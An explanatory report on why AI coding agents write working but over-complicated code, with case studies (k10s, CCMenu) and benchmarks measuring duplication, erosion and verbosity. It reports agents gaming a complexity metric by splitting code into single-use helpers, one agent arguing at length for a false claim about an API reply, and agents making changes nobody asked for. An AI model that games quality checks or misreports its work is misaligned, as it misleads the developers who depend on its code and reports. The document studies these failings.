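# Why AI coding agents write working but over-complicated code, and whether human code-quality standards still matter

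## What code quality means and why programmers have cared about it

A coding agent is an AI model that reads a code repository (the folder of files that make up a program), edits the files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it reports that the task is done. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The programs these agents write often work but look bad to experienced programmers, because they repeat the same logic in several places, contain very large functions, and pass information around as plain text. Such code breaks standards that programmers have held for decades. Whether those standards still matter depends on what they were for, now that an agent can write the code and may well make the next change too.

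### One task, from request to passing tests

Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in a program's login file. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the result against an expected answer. The model first outputs a command to run the tests, and three fail. It reads the login file and the test file, edits the login file, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the model writes a short message reporting the fix. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, the harness, carries out each command and feeds the output back. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop at OpenAI. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user instead of another command.

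The model therefore decides when the work is finished, and in this example it stops because the tests pass. No step checks how readable the fix is or whether the same logic already existed in another file. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a new session starts without the earlier conversation, though saved notes and an instruction file (a text file of project rules, such as CLAUDE.md) carry over, so the next agent to work on the login file will learn about it mostly by reading it.

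### Working code and well-organised code

Suppose a shop gives members 10 percent off. Here is one way to write the checkout and the invoice in the programming language Python:

```python
def checkout_total(price, is_member):
    if is_member:
        return price * 90 / 100
    return price

def invoice_line(price, is_member):
    if is_member:
        return "Total: " + str(price * 90 / 100)
    return "Total: " + str(price)
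```

And here is another, in which the invoice reuses the checkout's answer:

```python
def checkout_total(price, is_member):
    if is_member:
        return price * 90 / 100
    return price

def invoice_line(price, is_member):
    return "Total: " + str(checkout_total(price, is_member))
```

For a member's order of 200, both versions give 180.0 at checkout and "Total: 180.0" on the invoice, so both pass any test that checks those results. They are equal in functional correctness, which is whether a program does what somebody asked for, but differ in internal quality, which is how the program's code is organised and is not visible to its users.

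Now the shop raises the discount to 15 percent. In the first version, a programmer has to change two numbers. If they miss the one for the invoice, the shop charges 170 but bills 180. The tests may not catch this, because the old invoice test still expects 180 and the forgotten copy still returns it. In the second version, the programmer changes one number and the same test fails at once, so they find out that the invoice has changed too.

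Duplication in this sense means keeping one rule in more than one place, not having text that merely happens to match. In *Structured design*, Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) imagine a programmer gathering four unrelated instructions that recur throughout a program into one shared module (a named, separate piece of the program). Later, one part of the program that uses the module needs to read from tape instead of punched cards, and changing the module breaks all the other parts that use it. Merging everything that looks alike can therefore leave a programmer worse off than leaving it alone.

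People pay for internal quality because it makes code maintainable, meaning that others can easily and safely understand, change and extend it later. *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?* (2019), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, compares two apps that predict flight delays and behave identically. One has well-organized code and costs $10, while the other has tangled code and costs $6. The $6 app is the better deal at first. A few months later, the $10 app is gaining features every week, while the author of the $6 app is struggling to release a single feature and losing customers.

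That is a story, and the essay's author admits that numbers are hard to find because nobody knows how to measure what a software team produces. The claim that poor code slows developers down within weeks rests on asking skilled developers. A note from 2024 adds a study by Adam Tornhill and Markus Borg of 39 commercial code bases, in which resolving an issue took more than twice as long in low-quality code. Tornhill and Borg used their own proprietary tool to classify code as low quality.

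### Architecture, coupling and god objects

A program's architecture is its main parts, what each is responsible for, and which may depend on which. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) is the classic demonstration that architecture matters. It divides a small indexing program into modules in two different ways. The program reads lines of text, rotates the words of each line in every possible way, and prints all the results in alphabetical order. In the first division, the modules followed the steps of the work (read, rotate, sort, print) and all worked directly on the same tables in memory. In the second, only one module depended on how the lines were stored, and the others called it to get each character.

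Both designs work, and Parnas noted that they could be identical in the form the machine runs. He then compared how the designs would handle changes a customer might want. A new input format affects one module in either design. A new way of storing the characters affects every module in the first design but only one in the second.

What ties the first design together is coupling, the degree to which a connection between two modules makes one depend on the other. Shared data produces a great deal of it. If M modules share N pieces of data, Stevens and colleagues counted

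N × M × (M − 1)

paths along which a change or an error can spread, because each module can disturb each of the others through each item. Three modules with 25 shared variables have 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 such paths. Ten modules sharing the same 25 variables have 2,250. Many of those paths will never carry an error, but the programmer making a change does not know in advance which ones.

A god object is an extreme case of this problem. It holds the state and responsibilities of many unrelated parts of a program, so almost any change involves it. *Measuring Program Comprehension*, a 2018 field study of professional developers by Xia, Bao and colleagues, describes a milder case, a unit of more than 2,000 lines that handled buying stocks, selling them, buying on margin and short selling. One developer who was looking for a bug spent half an hour just understanding the unit.

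### A named field against position 3

Programs also differ in how they hold information. Here is an investment as a record with named fields, in the language Kotlin, followed by a line that reads one of them:

```kotlin
data class Holding(val fund: String, val currency: String,
                   val owner: String, val allocation: Double)

holding.allocation
```

And here is the same investment as a list of strings (pieces of plain text):

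```kotlin
val holding = listOf("Alpha", "EUR", "Chen", "0.25")

holding.get(3).toDouble()
```

Kotlin counts from zero, so position 3 is the fourth item. Here it means "allocation", but nothing in the list records that. In the first version, if a programmer misspells the field, the compiler (the program that translates source code into runnable form) will not build the program. In the second, if someone inserts a new item near the front of the list, the code still compiles, but position 3 now holds the owner's name. The program crashes when it tries to turn "Chen" into a number. If position 3 had held another number instead, the program would have kept running with the wrong value. This is untyped string data, meaning structured information kept as plain strings, string lists or string-keyed maps, so that the compiler cannot check its use. Programmers have long joked about "stringly typed"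 code, which the blogger Scott Hanselman describes as passing strings around when a better type exists.

In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026) describes asking an agent to extend a Mac application that shows the status of software builds. Some requests to the build server carry an access token and some do not, and Apple's language Swift has a type for this, "a string or nothing". The agent had declared the token compulsory. When the compiler reported an error, the agent passed an empty string whenever there was no token. The code then compiled and more or less worked, but it relied on an empty string meaning "no token", a convention that no compiler enforces, and every place that used the function needed the same patch. The right fix was to add one question mark to the function's declaration. Doernenburg calls his experiment an anecdote, and this part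 of it used Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is now several generations old. He found the code from a later model better, though still not of high quality.

### Counting the paths through a function

A static metric is a number that a tool computes from the text of code without running it. The best known after plain length is cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, proposed as a count of the independent paths through a piece of code. Here is a ten-line function that adds up postage:

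```python
def postage(parcels, abroad):
    total = 0
    for weight in parcels:
        fee = 5
        if weight > 10:
            fee = fee + 8
        if abroad and weight > 2:
            fee = fee + 12
        total = total + fee
    return total
```

The shortcut is to count the decisions and add one. The loop is one decision, whether to repeat or stop, and the test for heavy parcels is another. The line with "and" contains two conditions, and McCabe counted both because "and" is shorthand for one "if" inside another. That makes four decisions and a complexity of 5.

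The definition behind the shortcut gives the same answer. It represents the function as blocks of uninterrupted code, with an arrow for each possible jump between them. A single function with e arrows and n blocks has a complexity of e − n + 2. This one has 12 arrows and 9 blocks, so its complexity is 12 − 9 + 2 = 5.

McCabe counted independent paths because the total number of paths can become impractically large. His example was a 50-line program with 25 "if" statements in a row, which has about 33.5 million (2^25) possible paths but a cyclomatic complexity of 26, the number of independent paths. He advised programmers to stay at or below 10, a limit he called "reasonable, but not magical", but made an exception for long lists of independent cases, which score high even though they are easy to follow.

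His evidence that the number measured anything real was thin by modern standards. On one graphics project, the ranking of 24 subroutines by complexity closely matched the team's own ranking by reliability, but the team had picked those subroutines because they were troublesome. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that the length of a piece of code correlates strongly with earlier measures of how hard it is to understand, and may confound earlier results. That caution applies to any complexity score, including newer measures of agent-written code such as verbosity (the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns) and structural erosion (the share of a program's complexity that sits in already complex functions).

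### Technical debt

Technical debt is future work created by a shortcut that met an immediate need. The metaphor comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a report on software that managed cash investments. Cunningham's team grew the product step by step from a prototype and rewrote the mature parts many times. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. The debt is the immature code, the interest is the time programmers later spend working with code that is not quite right, and the repayment is a rewrite.

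Cunningham was defending technical debt, although people often use the term as a polite word for sloppiness. He argued that a little debt speeds development if the team pays it back promptly, and he granted that immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely. But he warned that if too much of it builds up and nobody consolidates it, no one can master the program and whole organisations come to a standstill.

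In Cunningham's debt metaphor, code accrues interest only when somebody works on it. A script that is run once and thrown away accrues none, however ugly it is. Cunningham measured the interest in minutes of a programmer's time, and it is unclear whether that unit still makes sense when the programmer is a machine.

### Where the standards come from

The traditional case for code quality starts from the observation that people read code much more often than they write it. *PEP 8*, the official style guide for Python (van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan, 2001), bases its rules on this observation. Xia and colleagues recorded 78 developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for a total of 3,148 working hours, and inferred what each person was doing from clicks, keystrokes and open windows. The developers spent about 58 percent of their time understanding the program, 24 percent navigating around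 it and 5 percent editing code.

The researchers also examined 200 stretches in which a developer had spent more than twenty minutes trying to understand something. Missing or poor comments contributed to 92 of them, meaningless names to 75, and very long classes or functions to 63. Tidy code could also be hard to follow. In 38 of the stretches, developers were working through layers of general and specialised classes, which programmers use to avoid repeating themselves. The interviewees who complained about this all had less than five years' experience.

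The other half of the case is human memory. Stevens and colleagues argued that problems are hardest when a person must consider every aspect at once, so a good design lets the programmer think about one piece and forget the rest. The textbook that Constantine later wrote with Edward Yourdon follows the same order of argument. Its chapter on human information processing comes directly before the one on coupling, according to the table of contents that Verhoeff (2000) reproduces in *Structured Design by Yourdon and Constantine*.

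But some standards depend on human limits more than others. Some are almost entirely about how people see code on a screen. Python's official style guide limits lines to 79 characters so that several files fit side by side in a window, and it breaks a long formula before the plus sign so that people can see which sign goes with which number. Neither rule has an obvious use for a reader that doesn't rely on sight.

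Others follow from how changes spread through a program. If a discount rule appears in five places, changing the discount takes five edits, whoever makes them. The storage change in Parnas's example affects every module of his first design, however clever the programmer is. A tireless editor might find all five copies quickly and change each with less effort, but all five still need changing, and missing one is still a bug.

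Limits on function size and complexity are based partly on properties of the code and partly on the abilities of its readers. A function with forty independent paths needs many tests no matter who reads it. People, or at least readers with limited working memory, will also find it hard to keep in mind.

### Three readers

Parnas remarked in passing that the runnable form of a program is only for running, and that people use its other forms to change and understand it. It makes no difference to the computer which of the two discount programs it runs. For fifty years, the difference mattered only to human programmers. Now it also matters to the next agent that opens the files, often with no memory of how they came to be that way.

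Some programmers think this means the old standards no longer matter. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a 2026 post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, quotes their slogan that "source code is the new assembly code", meaning low-level text that machines produce and hardly anyone reads. The post counters that people still have to debug code and audit it for compliance, and that clear code may also be easier for agents to read. Doernenburg holds that complicated codebases are harder for both agents and people to work with.

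Researchers can test that last claim. The computer, people and the next agent to work on the code now all read it, but programmers wrote their standards for people. How much do those standards help the agent?

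## What the over-complicated code looks like

k10s is a dashboard for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. It shows what is running and where, one screen (or "view") at a time. Its developer, who goes by dropbox_miner online, built it with Claude over about seven months and 234 commits, a commit being one saved set of changes. They described the result in May 2026 in *I'm going back to writing code by hand*, a post on the project's blog. For those seven months they had prompted and shipped "without ever sitting down and actually reading the code Claude wrote".

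### Inside k10s

One file had grown to 1,690 lines. A single structure held the state of every view, meaning everything the program has to remember while it runs, such as which rows are on screen and which one the user has selected. Programmers call a structure like this a god object. An update function of about 500 lines, with 110 branches, changed that state.

If each branch is one decision, McCabe's shortcut gives the function a complexity of about 111. He advised a limit of 10, with an exception for long lists of independent cases. The k10s branches were not independent, because they worked on a shared structure, although a function that matches each key press to an action can look like such a list.

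The code also compared strings where a programmer would normally define a type. Suppose the program stores the current view's name as a string and runs one branch only if that string equals "pods" (a pod is Kubernetes's smallest unit of running software). If someone mistypes this as "pod", the program still compiles, but the branch never runs. If each view had a named constant instead, the compiler would reject the misspelling.

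Table rows were lists of strings too, and the program sorted them by position. Here is a simplified version in Go, the language of k10s, with invented columns for a machine's name, its type, its status and its number of free processors:

```go
row := []string{"node-a", "gpu", "ready", "7"}

sort.Slice(rows, func(i, j int) bool {
    return rows[i][3] < rows[j][3]
})
```

Position 3 is the number of free processors, so this sorts by it. Now the developer asks for a new column, the machine's region, right after the name:

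```go
row := []string{"node-a", "eu-west", "gpu", "ready", "7"}
```

Position 3 now holds the status. The sorting code hasn't changed and still compiles, the new column appears on screen, and the table still reorders when the user sorts it. But the sort puts "busy" machines before "ready" ones and ignores the number of free processors. In the earlier investment example, the program at least crashed when it tried to turn "Chen" into a number. Here the code converts nothing, and any two strings can be compared, so there is no crash or error message. A test that checks whether the new column appears will pass.

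With a named field, the comparison would be `rows[i].free < rows[j].free`, and adding a column would not affect it. The field could also hold a number instead of a string. Strings sort character by character, so the string version puts "10" before "7" even when it compares the right column.

The shared structure caused a failure that was easier to see. When Claude added one new view, the other views came up empty. A toy program shows how sharing state makes this possible:

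```go
type Model struct {
    view   string
    filter string
    rows   [][]string
}

func openNodes(m *Model) {
    m.view = "nodes"
    m.filter = "gpu"
}

func openPods(m *Model) {
    m.view = "pods"
}
```

Suppose the program displays only the rows that match the filter. Before `openNodes` was written, no view set a filter, and `openPods` was correct. Now, if a user opens the list of nodes and goes back to the pods, the filter is still set to "gpu", no pod matches it, and the screen is blank. The code in `openPods` hasn't changed, and a test that opens the pods first will still pass.

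The quick repair is to clear the filter in `openPods`, and then in every other view. Each view added later also has to clear any filter left by another view. If each view had its own filter, none of them would need this extra code.

### What the k10s case can show

k10s had no design for the agent to follow. In a discussion of the post, dropbox_miner blamed that lack, and the hope that the AI would keep the program's structure sound by itself over 30 sessions. A person who added features for seven months without a plan might also end up with a god object, and nobody built a second k10s by hand for comparison.

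The code did break one rule that predated the project. The framework behind k10s restricts where a program may change its state, and the code changed state elsewhere. Such rules help prevent data races, in which two parts of a program alter the same data at the same moment. k10s also had a data race. The developer has since begun rewriting k10s in Rust and said that Rust's compiler would have caught the data race.

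It is also one project, begun with models from late 2025. dropbox_miner agreed with a commenter that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, involves the user in decisions much more. But a newer model would still have to deal with the existing structure, and Claude broke other things in several attempts to untangle it.

### CCMenu, with a design and a reviewer

In Doernenburg's experiment, unlike in k10s, the application already had an architecture and the developer looked closely at what the agent wrote. Doernenburg wanted CCMenu, his Mac application that showed the status of builds on GitHub, to also support GitLab, a similar service. He directed the agent to the three files that fetch and interpret this information from GitHub and asked for the same functionality for GitLab.

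Much of the result was fine. The agent correctly matched GitLab's "projects" to GitHub's "repositories" and handled a difference in how the two services structure their responses.

The agent's first mistake was with the access token. In the existing GitHub code, a programmer can see from the token's type whether a request needs a login. A request for a user's public repositories takes an optional token, while a request for private ones takes a compulsory token because it makes no sense without a login. The agent made the token compulsory in all the GitLab versions, although it had correctly made it optional in the shared function underneath them. The code compiled, and the problem surfaced only in the next step, when the agent built the screen for adding projects and had no token to pass.

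After the agent patched this with empty strings, a programmer could no longer tell from a function's declaration whether the request needs a login.

Doernenburg found several other flaws:

- The agent wanted to add a cache (a store of earlier results that saves fetching them again). CCMenu did not need one, and the agent could not explain why it had suggested it.
- On GitHub, users and organisations overlap in a way that programs have to handle. On GitLab they don't, but the agent wrote complicated logic for the overlap anyway. Pointing it to the right page of the documentation was not enough to talk it out of this.
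- The agent built web addresses from scratch in several places when functions for this already existed. Its copies often left out a feature of the originals, an option to send requests to a different server during testing.

He also describes a functional error that anyone looking at the screen could notice, whereas the other flaws were in code that worked. CCMenu shows a picture of the person who started a build, and GitLab supplies the picture's address only in reply to a separate request. Both agents he tried got this wrong, and Claude Code produced a long argument that the address was in the first reply. He wrote that part of the code without an agent.

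The duplicated addresses made the code behave inconsistently from the day the agent wrote it. If a programmer redirected CCMenu to a test server, some requests would still go to the real one.

Doernenburg does not say how many sound decisions the agent made for each bad one, so his list of flaws doesn't show how often it made bad ones. He also does not always say whether a flaw came from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he used in the summer of 2025, or from Sonnet 4.5, which he used later.

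### Needle in the Repo

In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to count such decisions. They wrote 21 small C++ programs, each with a change request that a programmer could meet either with a shortcut or in a way that respects the program's structure. Both approaches can produce the right behaviour.

In one example, the program already has code that reads and validates filters, and the request is to accept filters typed on one line, such as "status=open, priority=3". A good solution converts the line into the program's filter format and passes it to the existing code. The shortcut is to write separate code to read the line, with its own rules about what counts as a valid number.

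The model received the program and a short, ordinary request that did not mention quality. To pass, a solution had to satisfy both hidden tests of its behaviour and hidden structural checks for signs of the shortcut. Ten of the tasks were single changes, and eleven were sequences in which each request built on the code written for the previous one.

Zhu and colleagues ran 23 configurations, each pairing a model with a way of running it. Eleven were agents that could look around the program's files, and the other twelve were direct calls to a model with the relevant text supplied.

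The simplest task involves a function that adds two whole numbers. Over three steps, the model has to extend it to other types of number. Most configurations wrote a copy for each type:

```cpp
int    add(int a, int b)       { return a + b; }
double add(double a, double b) { return a + b; }
// and again for float and long long
```

The structural check wanted one definition that works for every type, which C++ calls a template:

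```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

According to the paper's text, 17 of the 23 configurations passed the behaviour tests with copies like these, although its case-by-case table gives 13. Either way, most configurations did this. The duplication does little harm because the meaning of addition won't change. Each new type needs one more line, which some C++ programmers would happily accept.

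Another task is closer to what went wrong in k10s. One module has to pass a packet of data to the next, which is responsible for checking it and adding to it. In 15 of 23 configurations according to the text, or 11 according to the table, the handover worked, but the function that passed the data also did some of the receiving module's job.

The average configuration passed 36.2 percent of the 21 tasks. The best two, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 running as agents, each passed 12 tasks, or 57 percent. Configurations passed 53.5 percent of the single changes but only 20.6 percent of the sequences. They did worst at keeping modules from depending on things they don't need, where 2 of 46 attempts passed.

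These figures do not mean that nearly two thirds of the code was badly organised, because a solution could also fail by not working. The 483 attempts divide like this:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed both kinds of check | 36.2% |
| Worked, but failed the structural check | 13.3% |
| Failed only the behaviour tests | 31.5% |
| Failed both | 10.4% |
| Did not build | 8.7% |

The second row represents 64 attempts that worked but took a structural shortcut. Another 175 passed everything, so the shortcuts make up about 27 percent of the working solutions. The paper's case-by-case table lists only 32 such attempts, which would lower the share to about 15 percent. The true share for this set of tasks is probably between the two, unless the count of full passes is also wrong, though the text and the table agree on that count.

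Even that range may not hold in everyday use. The agents could read files but not run commands, so they could not compile or test their code, which is most of what a coding agent normally does between edits. Each configuration tried each task only once. The structural checks mostly search for telltale text, so a good solution in an unexpected form could fail them. Zhu and colleagues tried the checks on intended solutions, shortcuts and near misses until the checks separated these reliably, but the researchers had written all of those examples themselves. The newest models in the study date from early 2026.

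A low pass rate can reflect code that doesn't work as well as a failure to reuse existing code. None of the 23 configurations passed the filter task, and the case-by-case table lists wrong behaviour or code that did not build as at least part of the reason for every failure.

### The forms it takes

Five forms account for most of this code.

**Duplication** is the most familiar form. The duplicate is often a near-copy under another name, which is harder to find than an exact copy. Willison's *After months of coding with LLMs* relays a 2025 example from the developer Alberto Fortin, who had used Claude and the code editor Cursor to rewrite a system. When Fortin finally reviewed the code, he found two files in the same directory doing much the same job. The same parameter was named "WebAPIprovider" in one file and "webApi" in the other, so a search for either name would have missed the other.

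**Special cases** are unnecessary branches for one particular situation. Sometimes a more general rule would have covered the situation, as with clearing the filter separately in each view. In other cases the situation never arises, as with the GitLab logic for overlapping users and organisations.

**Needless defensive checks** guard against failures that cannot happen. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParanoiaEval*, built tasks to provoke them. One task asks the agent to replace an old way of counting the 1s in a binary number with Python's newer `bit_count` function, in two places. The function exists in Python 3.10 and later, and the project supports nothing older. So the whole change is two lines like this one:

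```python
ones = bitmap.bit_count()
```

The defensive version prepares for a Python that the project does not support:

```python
try:
    ones = bitmap.bit_count()
except AttributeError:
    ones = bin(bitmap).count("1")
```

The last line will never run, but the next programmer to read it may conclude that somebody still uses an old version of Python, and keep supporting that version.

Whether a check is needless depends on facts outside the function. Luo and colleagues made a second version of each task with one fact changed. In the second version of this task, a note says that another tool, still on Python 3.8, copies the file, so the fallback might be useful. They tested eight models in Claude Code and Codex, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 50 tasks where something in the project ruled the failure out, agents still guarded against it in 30 percent of runs on average,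 from 13 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 49 percent for Opus 5. Without that evidence, the average was 39 percent, so the agents did respond to it, but not by much.

An AI judge made these decisions and agreed with human experts on 96.5 percent of a sample of 200 runs. The counts also include precautions that add no code to the program, such as unnecessary backups, so the share of runs with needless code is lower.

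**Needless layers** are parts that stand between other parts without doing useful work. They include a wrapper that only passes a request along, a setting nobody will change, and a general-purpose system with a single use. The cache proposed for CCMenu is another example.

**Untyped string data** is the form behind the broken sorting in k10s and the empty-string tokens in CCMenu.

### Too much structure and too little

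Code that people call "over-complicated" can have too much structure or too little. Needless checks and layers are excess structure, and the repair is to delete them. Other code needs structure added: a god object needs separate state for each view, and rows of bare strings need a type with named fields. Duplication usually means that a shared function is missing or that the agent did not use the existing one.

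An agent can add unnecessary code and overlook existing code in the same piece of work. Doernenburg's agent proposed a cache that CCMenu did not need, and it ignored the address functions that CCMenu already had.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, give some idea of the proportions. They took successful fixes by AI models to real bugs in Python projects and compared each one with the fix a human had written. To keep the comparison fair, they left out tests, new files and anything that was not Python. For every model, more than 15 percent of the successful fixes were over one and a half times as long as the human version. Two small AI models then judged why the longer fixes were longer, and could give several reasons for each:

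| Reason for the extra length | Share of longer fixes |
|---|---|
| Wordy code, including duplicated logic and unused existing functions | about 60% |
| Changes nobody asked for | 50–65% |
| Needless defensive code | 20–30% |
| Too many comments | 20–30% |
| Needless classes, options or layers | about 10% |

Elaborate design is the rarest problem in these numbers. Far more often, the agent wrote long code where short code would have worked, or wrote new code when it could have reused code from elsewhere in the project. The judges were told to treat the human fix as the minimal, optimal solution and to name at least one reason every time, which probably inflates all the shares. Bug fixes are also small and give an agent little reason to add a new layer of abstraction, so the share in the last row might be higher for whole features.

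The other kind of fault is hard to detect from code length. The string rows in k10s take fewer lines than defining a type with named fields would. Using one structure for all views is also shorter than defining a separate one for each. A developer who looked only for bloat would find the needless fallback in the `bit_count` example, but could easily approve the code that broke the sorting.

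## How the code gets worse with each change

Nobody measured the k10s code as it got worse. Measuring that kind of decline takes many programs, a copy of each after every change, and the same sequence of changes for every agent. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models), was built for this. A team led by Gabriel Orlanski of the University of Wisconsin–Madison released it in March 2026 and later revised it.

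### Thirty-six programs and 196 checkpoints

Each of the 36 problems asks for a program, such as a backup scheduler, a password manager or a tool that grades spreadsheets. The agent writes a program to meet a first specification, without knowing everything the program will later have to do. It then receives a second specification that adds to the first, and it has to extend its own program. Each problem has three to eight of these steps, called checkpoints, for a total of 196 across all the problems.

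Every checkpoint begins a fresh session, so the agent has the files it wrote earlier but not the conversation in which it wrote them.

The specifications describe only the program's inputs and required outputs, so the agent chooses the files, the functions and how to structure the data. The benchmark leaves these choices to the agent because people have already made many of the design decisions when a task starts from an existing repository, according to *SlopCode Bench*, a page by Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark. The hidden tests check only whether the program's output matches the expected output.

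The standard prompt, which does not mention quality, tells the agent to write a program that fully meets the specification and adds, "That is all you need to do."

### A code searcher that outgrows its design

One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, it has to search Python files for either an exact piece of text or a regular expression, which is a pattern for matching text. An agent might write this:

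```python
def find_matches(text, rule):
    if rule["kind"] == "exact":
        spans = find_text(text, rule["pattern"])
    else:
        spans = find_regex(text, rule["pattern"])
    return [report(text, span) for span in spans]
```

This is good code for the first checkpoint. Both kinds of search produce a start and an end position, and one line of code reports them all. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++ files, which changes little because text search works the same way in any language.

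The third checkpoint adds patterns such as `print($X)`, where `$X` stands for any single piece of code. If the file contains `print(total(a, b))`, the tool has to find it and report that `$X` was `total(a, b)`. To do this reliably, the tool must match each opening bracket with its closing bracket, so it has to parse the file into a tree of its parts. It needs a parser for each of the three languages. `report` also has no place for the captured code.

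The agent can now add a third branch that does its own searching, capturing and reporting, or it can reorganise the program so that each kind of rule has its own search function and all of them return the same kind of result. The extra branch is the smaller edit, and both options pass the tests. Later checkpoints add automatic fixes and more languages, and each time the agent faces the same choice with more code to reorganise.

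In one run the developers show, the search function had 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint and contained nearly all of the decision logic. It checked the kind of rule, started looping through the results, and then checked the kind again further down.

Another problem, a command-line tool for managing resources, shows the same growth in numbers. Claude Opus 4.7's main function began with 38 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 13. Its complexity rose at every checkpoint, and by the eighth it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. At first the function left the reading of command-line options to argparse, a standard part of Python. Later the agent replaced this with a loop of its own, containing pairs of branches like this one:

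```python
elif tok == "--role":
    role = argv[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif tok.startswith("--role="):
    role = tok[len("--role="):]
    i += 1
```

The two branches handle `--role admin` and `--role=admin`, two ways of typing the same option. The function repeats both branches for six other options. Argparse accepts both forms without extra code.

### How the benchmark measures erosion

To calculate structural erosion, SlopCodeBench first gives each function a mass:

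mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root means that length counts, but not in full: a function four times as long has only twice the mass. Erosion is then

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

The limit of 10 is the one McCabe suggested. Take a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
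| A | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| B | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only A is above the limit, so erosion is 200 / 232 = 0.86.

If we cut A into four 25-line functions that run one after another, its 19 decisions (its complexity minus one) could be split so that the pieces have complexities of 6, 6, 6 and 5. No function is then above 10, so erosion falls to 0. But all 19 decisions are still there, and if the cuts fall at arbitrary places, a reader has to follow the same logic through four functions.

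Agents can lower the erosion score by moving code into helper functions that are used only once, which is a real problem for the measure. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) had a program report complex functions to agents while they worked, and erosion on SlopCodeBench fell to almost nothing. The researchers then merged the single-use helpers back into the code that called them. For three of the four models, only 8 to 18 percent of the improvement remained.

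The rest may still have been real improvement. Total branching also fell by 14 to 21 percent for those three models, so the agents had removed some decisions as well as moving others around. The researchers also read 20 of the largest reductions, from two of the models, and judged that 17 had divided the code into named, testable concepts. Splitting a function can be good programming, but erosion falls just as much when the split is arbitrary.

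Erosion can also conflict with other measures of structure. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compares two architectures under repeated changes by agents, and its erosion estimates are in the opposite direction from its main structural results.

### How it measures verbosity

The formula for verbosity is simpler:

verbosity = lines that are duplicated, wasteful or both ÷ all lines

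A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts only once. If a 200-line program has 60 wasteful lines and 20 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are in both groups, its verbosity is 70 / 200 = 0.35.

The benchmark uses 205 rules to find wasteful lines. Some catch pointless work, such as converting data to text and straight back. Others are closer to matters of style, such as the rule that flags `a < b and b < c` because Python allows the shorter `a < b < c`. The longer version would slow down few maintainers. A high verbosity score can therefore mean that a program repeats the same logic in five places, or just that its author didn't use Python's shortcuts.

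### What happened over the checkpoints

The developers tested 15 coding agents. Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Longer programs have more complex functions, but erosion is a share, so it doesn't rise just because the program grows. It rose because new code was going disproportionately into functions that were already complex, or was pushing simple functions up to a complexity of 10 or more.

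Nearly all of the increase in verbosity came from duplication. Duplicated code as a share of program size grew by 96 percent, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3 percent. So the agents wrote individual lines in much the same way at the end as at the beginning.

The best agent in these tests, GPT 5.5 running in Codex, passed 29 of 196 checkpoints, or 14.8 percent. No agent solved any problem from start to finish. These figures understate how well the programs worked, because a checkpoint counts as passed only if the agent also solved every earlier one. GPT 5.5 passed 28 percent of checkpoints when only the tests for the newest specification counted, and 67 percent when only the core tests counted. Most of its programs did their main job but failed on details. Other experiments are needed to tell whether the tangled code caused any of those failures.

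### Is human code any better?

For comparison, the developers applied the same measures to 473 Python projects written mainly by people. They took up to 30 versions from each project's history, 13,667 in total.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

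The agents' code was twice as eroded as people's code and more than twice as verbose. Only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the agents' average. But the human projects became more verbose almost as often as the agents' programs did, as the last row shows.

The developers also calculate that, per step, erosion built up about five times as fast in the agents' programs as in the human projects, and verbosity about seven times as fast. This comparison is weak because an agent's step is a whole new specification for a small program, while a human project's step is the gap between two sampled versions of a program that may be very large. Adding one messy feature changes the average of a 500-line program a lot but barely changes the average of a 50,000-line program.

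The difference in levels is harder to dismiss, but that comparison is also unfair. The agents were writing new programs, had been told to solve the task and do nothing else, and had nobody reviewing their code. The human projects were ones that people had kept maintaining, so the sample may have left out projects that became too messy to continue.

The most successful projects don't have consistently cleaner code than hobby projects. Projects with more than 10,000 stars on GitHub (a rough sign of popularity) averaged 0.37 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while hobby projects, with fewer than 100 stars, averaged 0.33 and 0.21. This weakens the objection that survival explains the gap, since one might then expect the most successful projects to have the cleanest code. However, even the hobby projects were maintained, so the sample leaves out the scripts that people write in an afternoon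 and abandon.

Some of the recent human code was probably written with AI, but the effect seems small. In the 321 projects with enough versions from both before and after January 2024, typical erosion rose by 0.014 and verbosity by 0.002.

The comparison has no group of people writing the same 36 programs under the same instructions. The nearest substitute is to give the same models a different kind of task. Chapados and colleagues ran four models from 2026 on SlopCodeBench and on Commit0, where an agent rebuilds an existing Python library from an outline. Their figures imply that, with no feedback about quality, erosion was roughly 0.43 to 0.83 on SlopCodeBench and 0.20 to 0.35 on Commit0. The real projects they used for a third set of tasks averaged 0.33 before the agents changed them.

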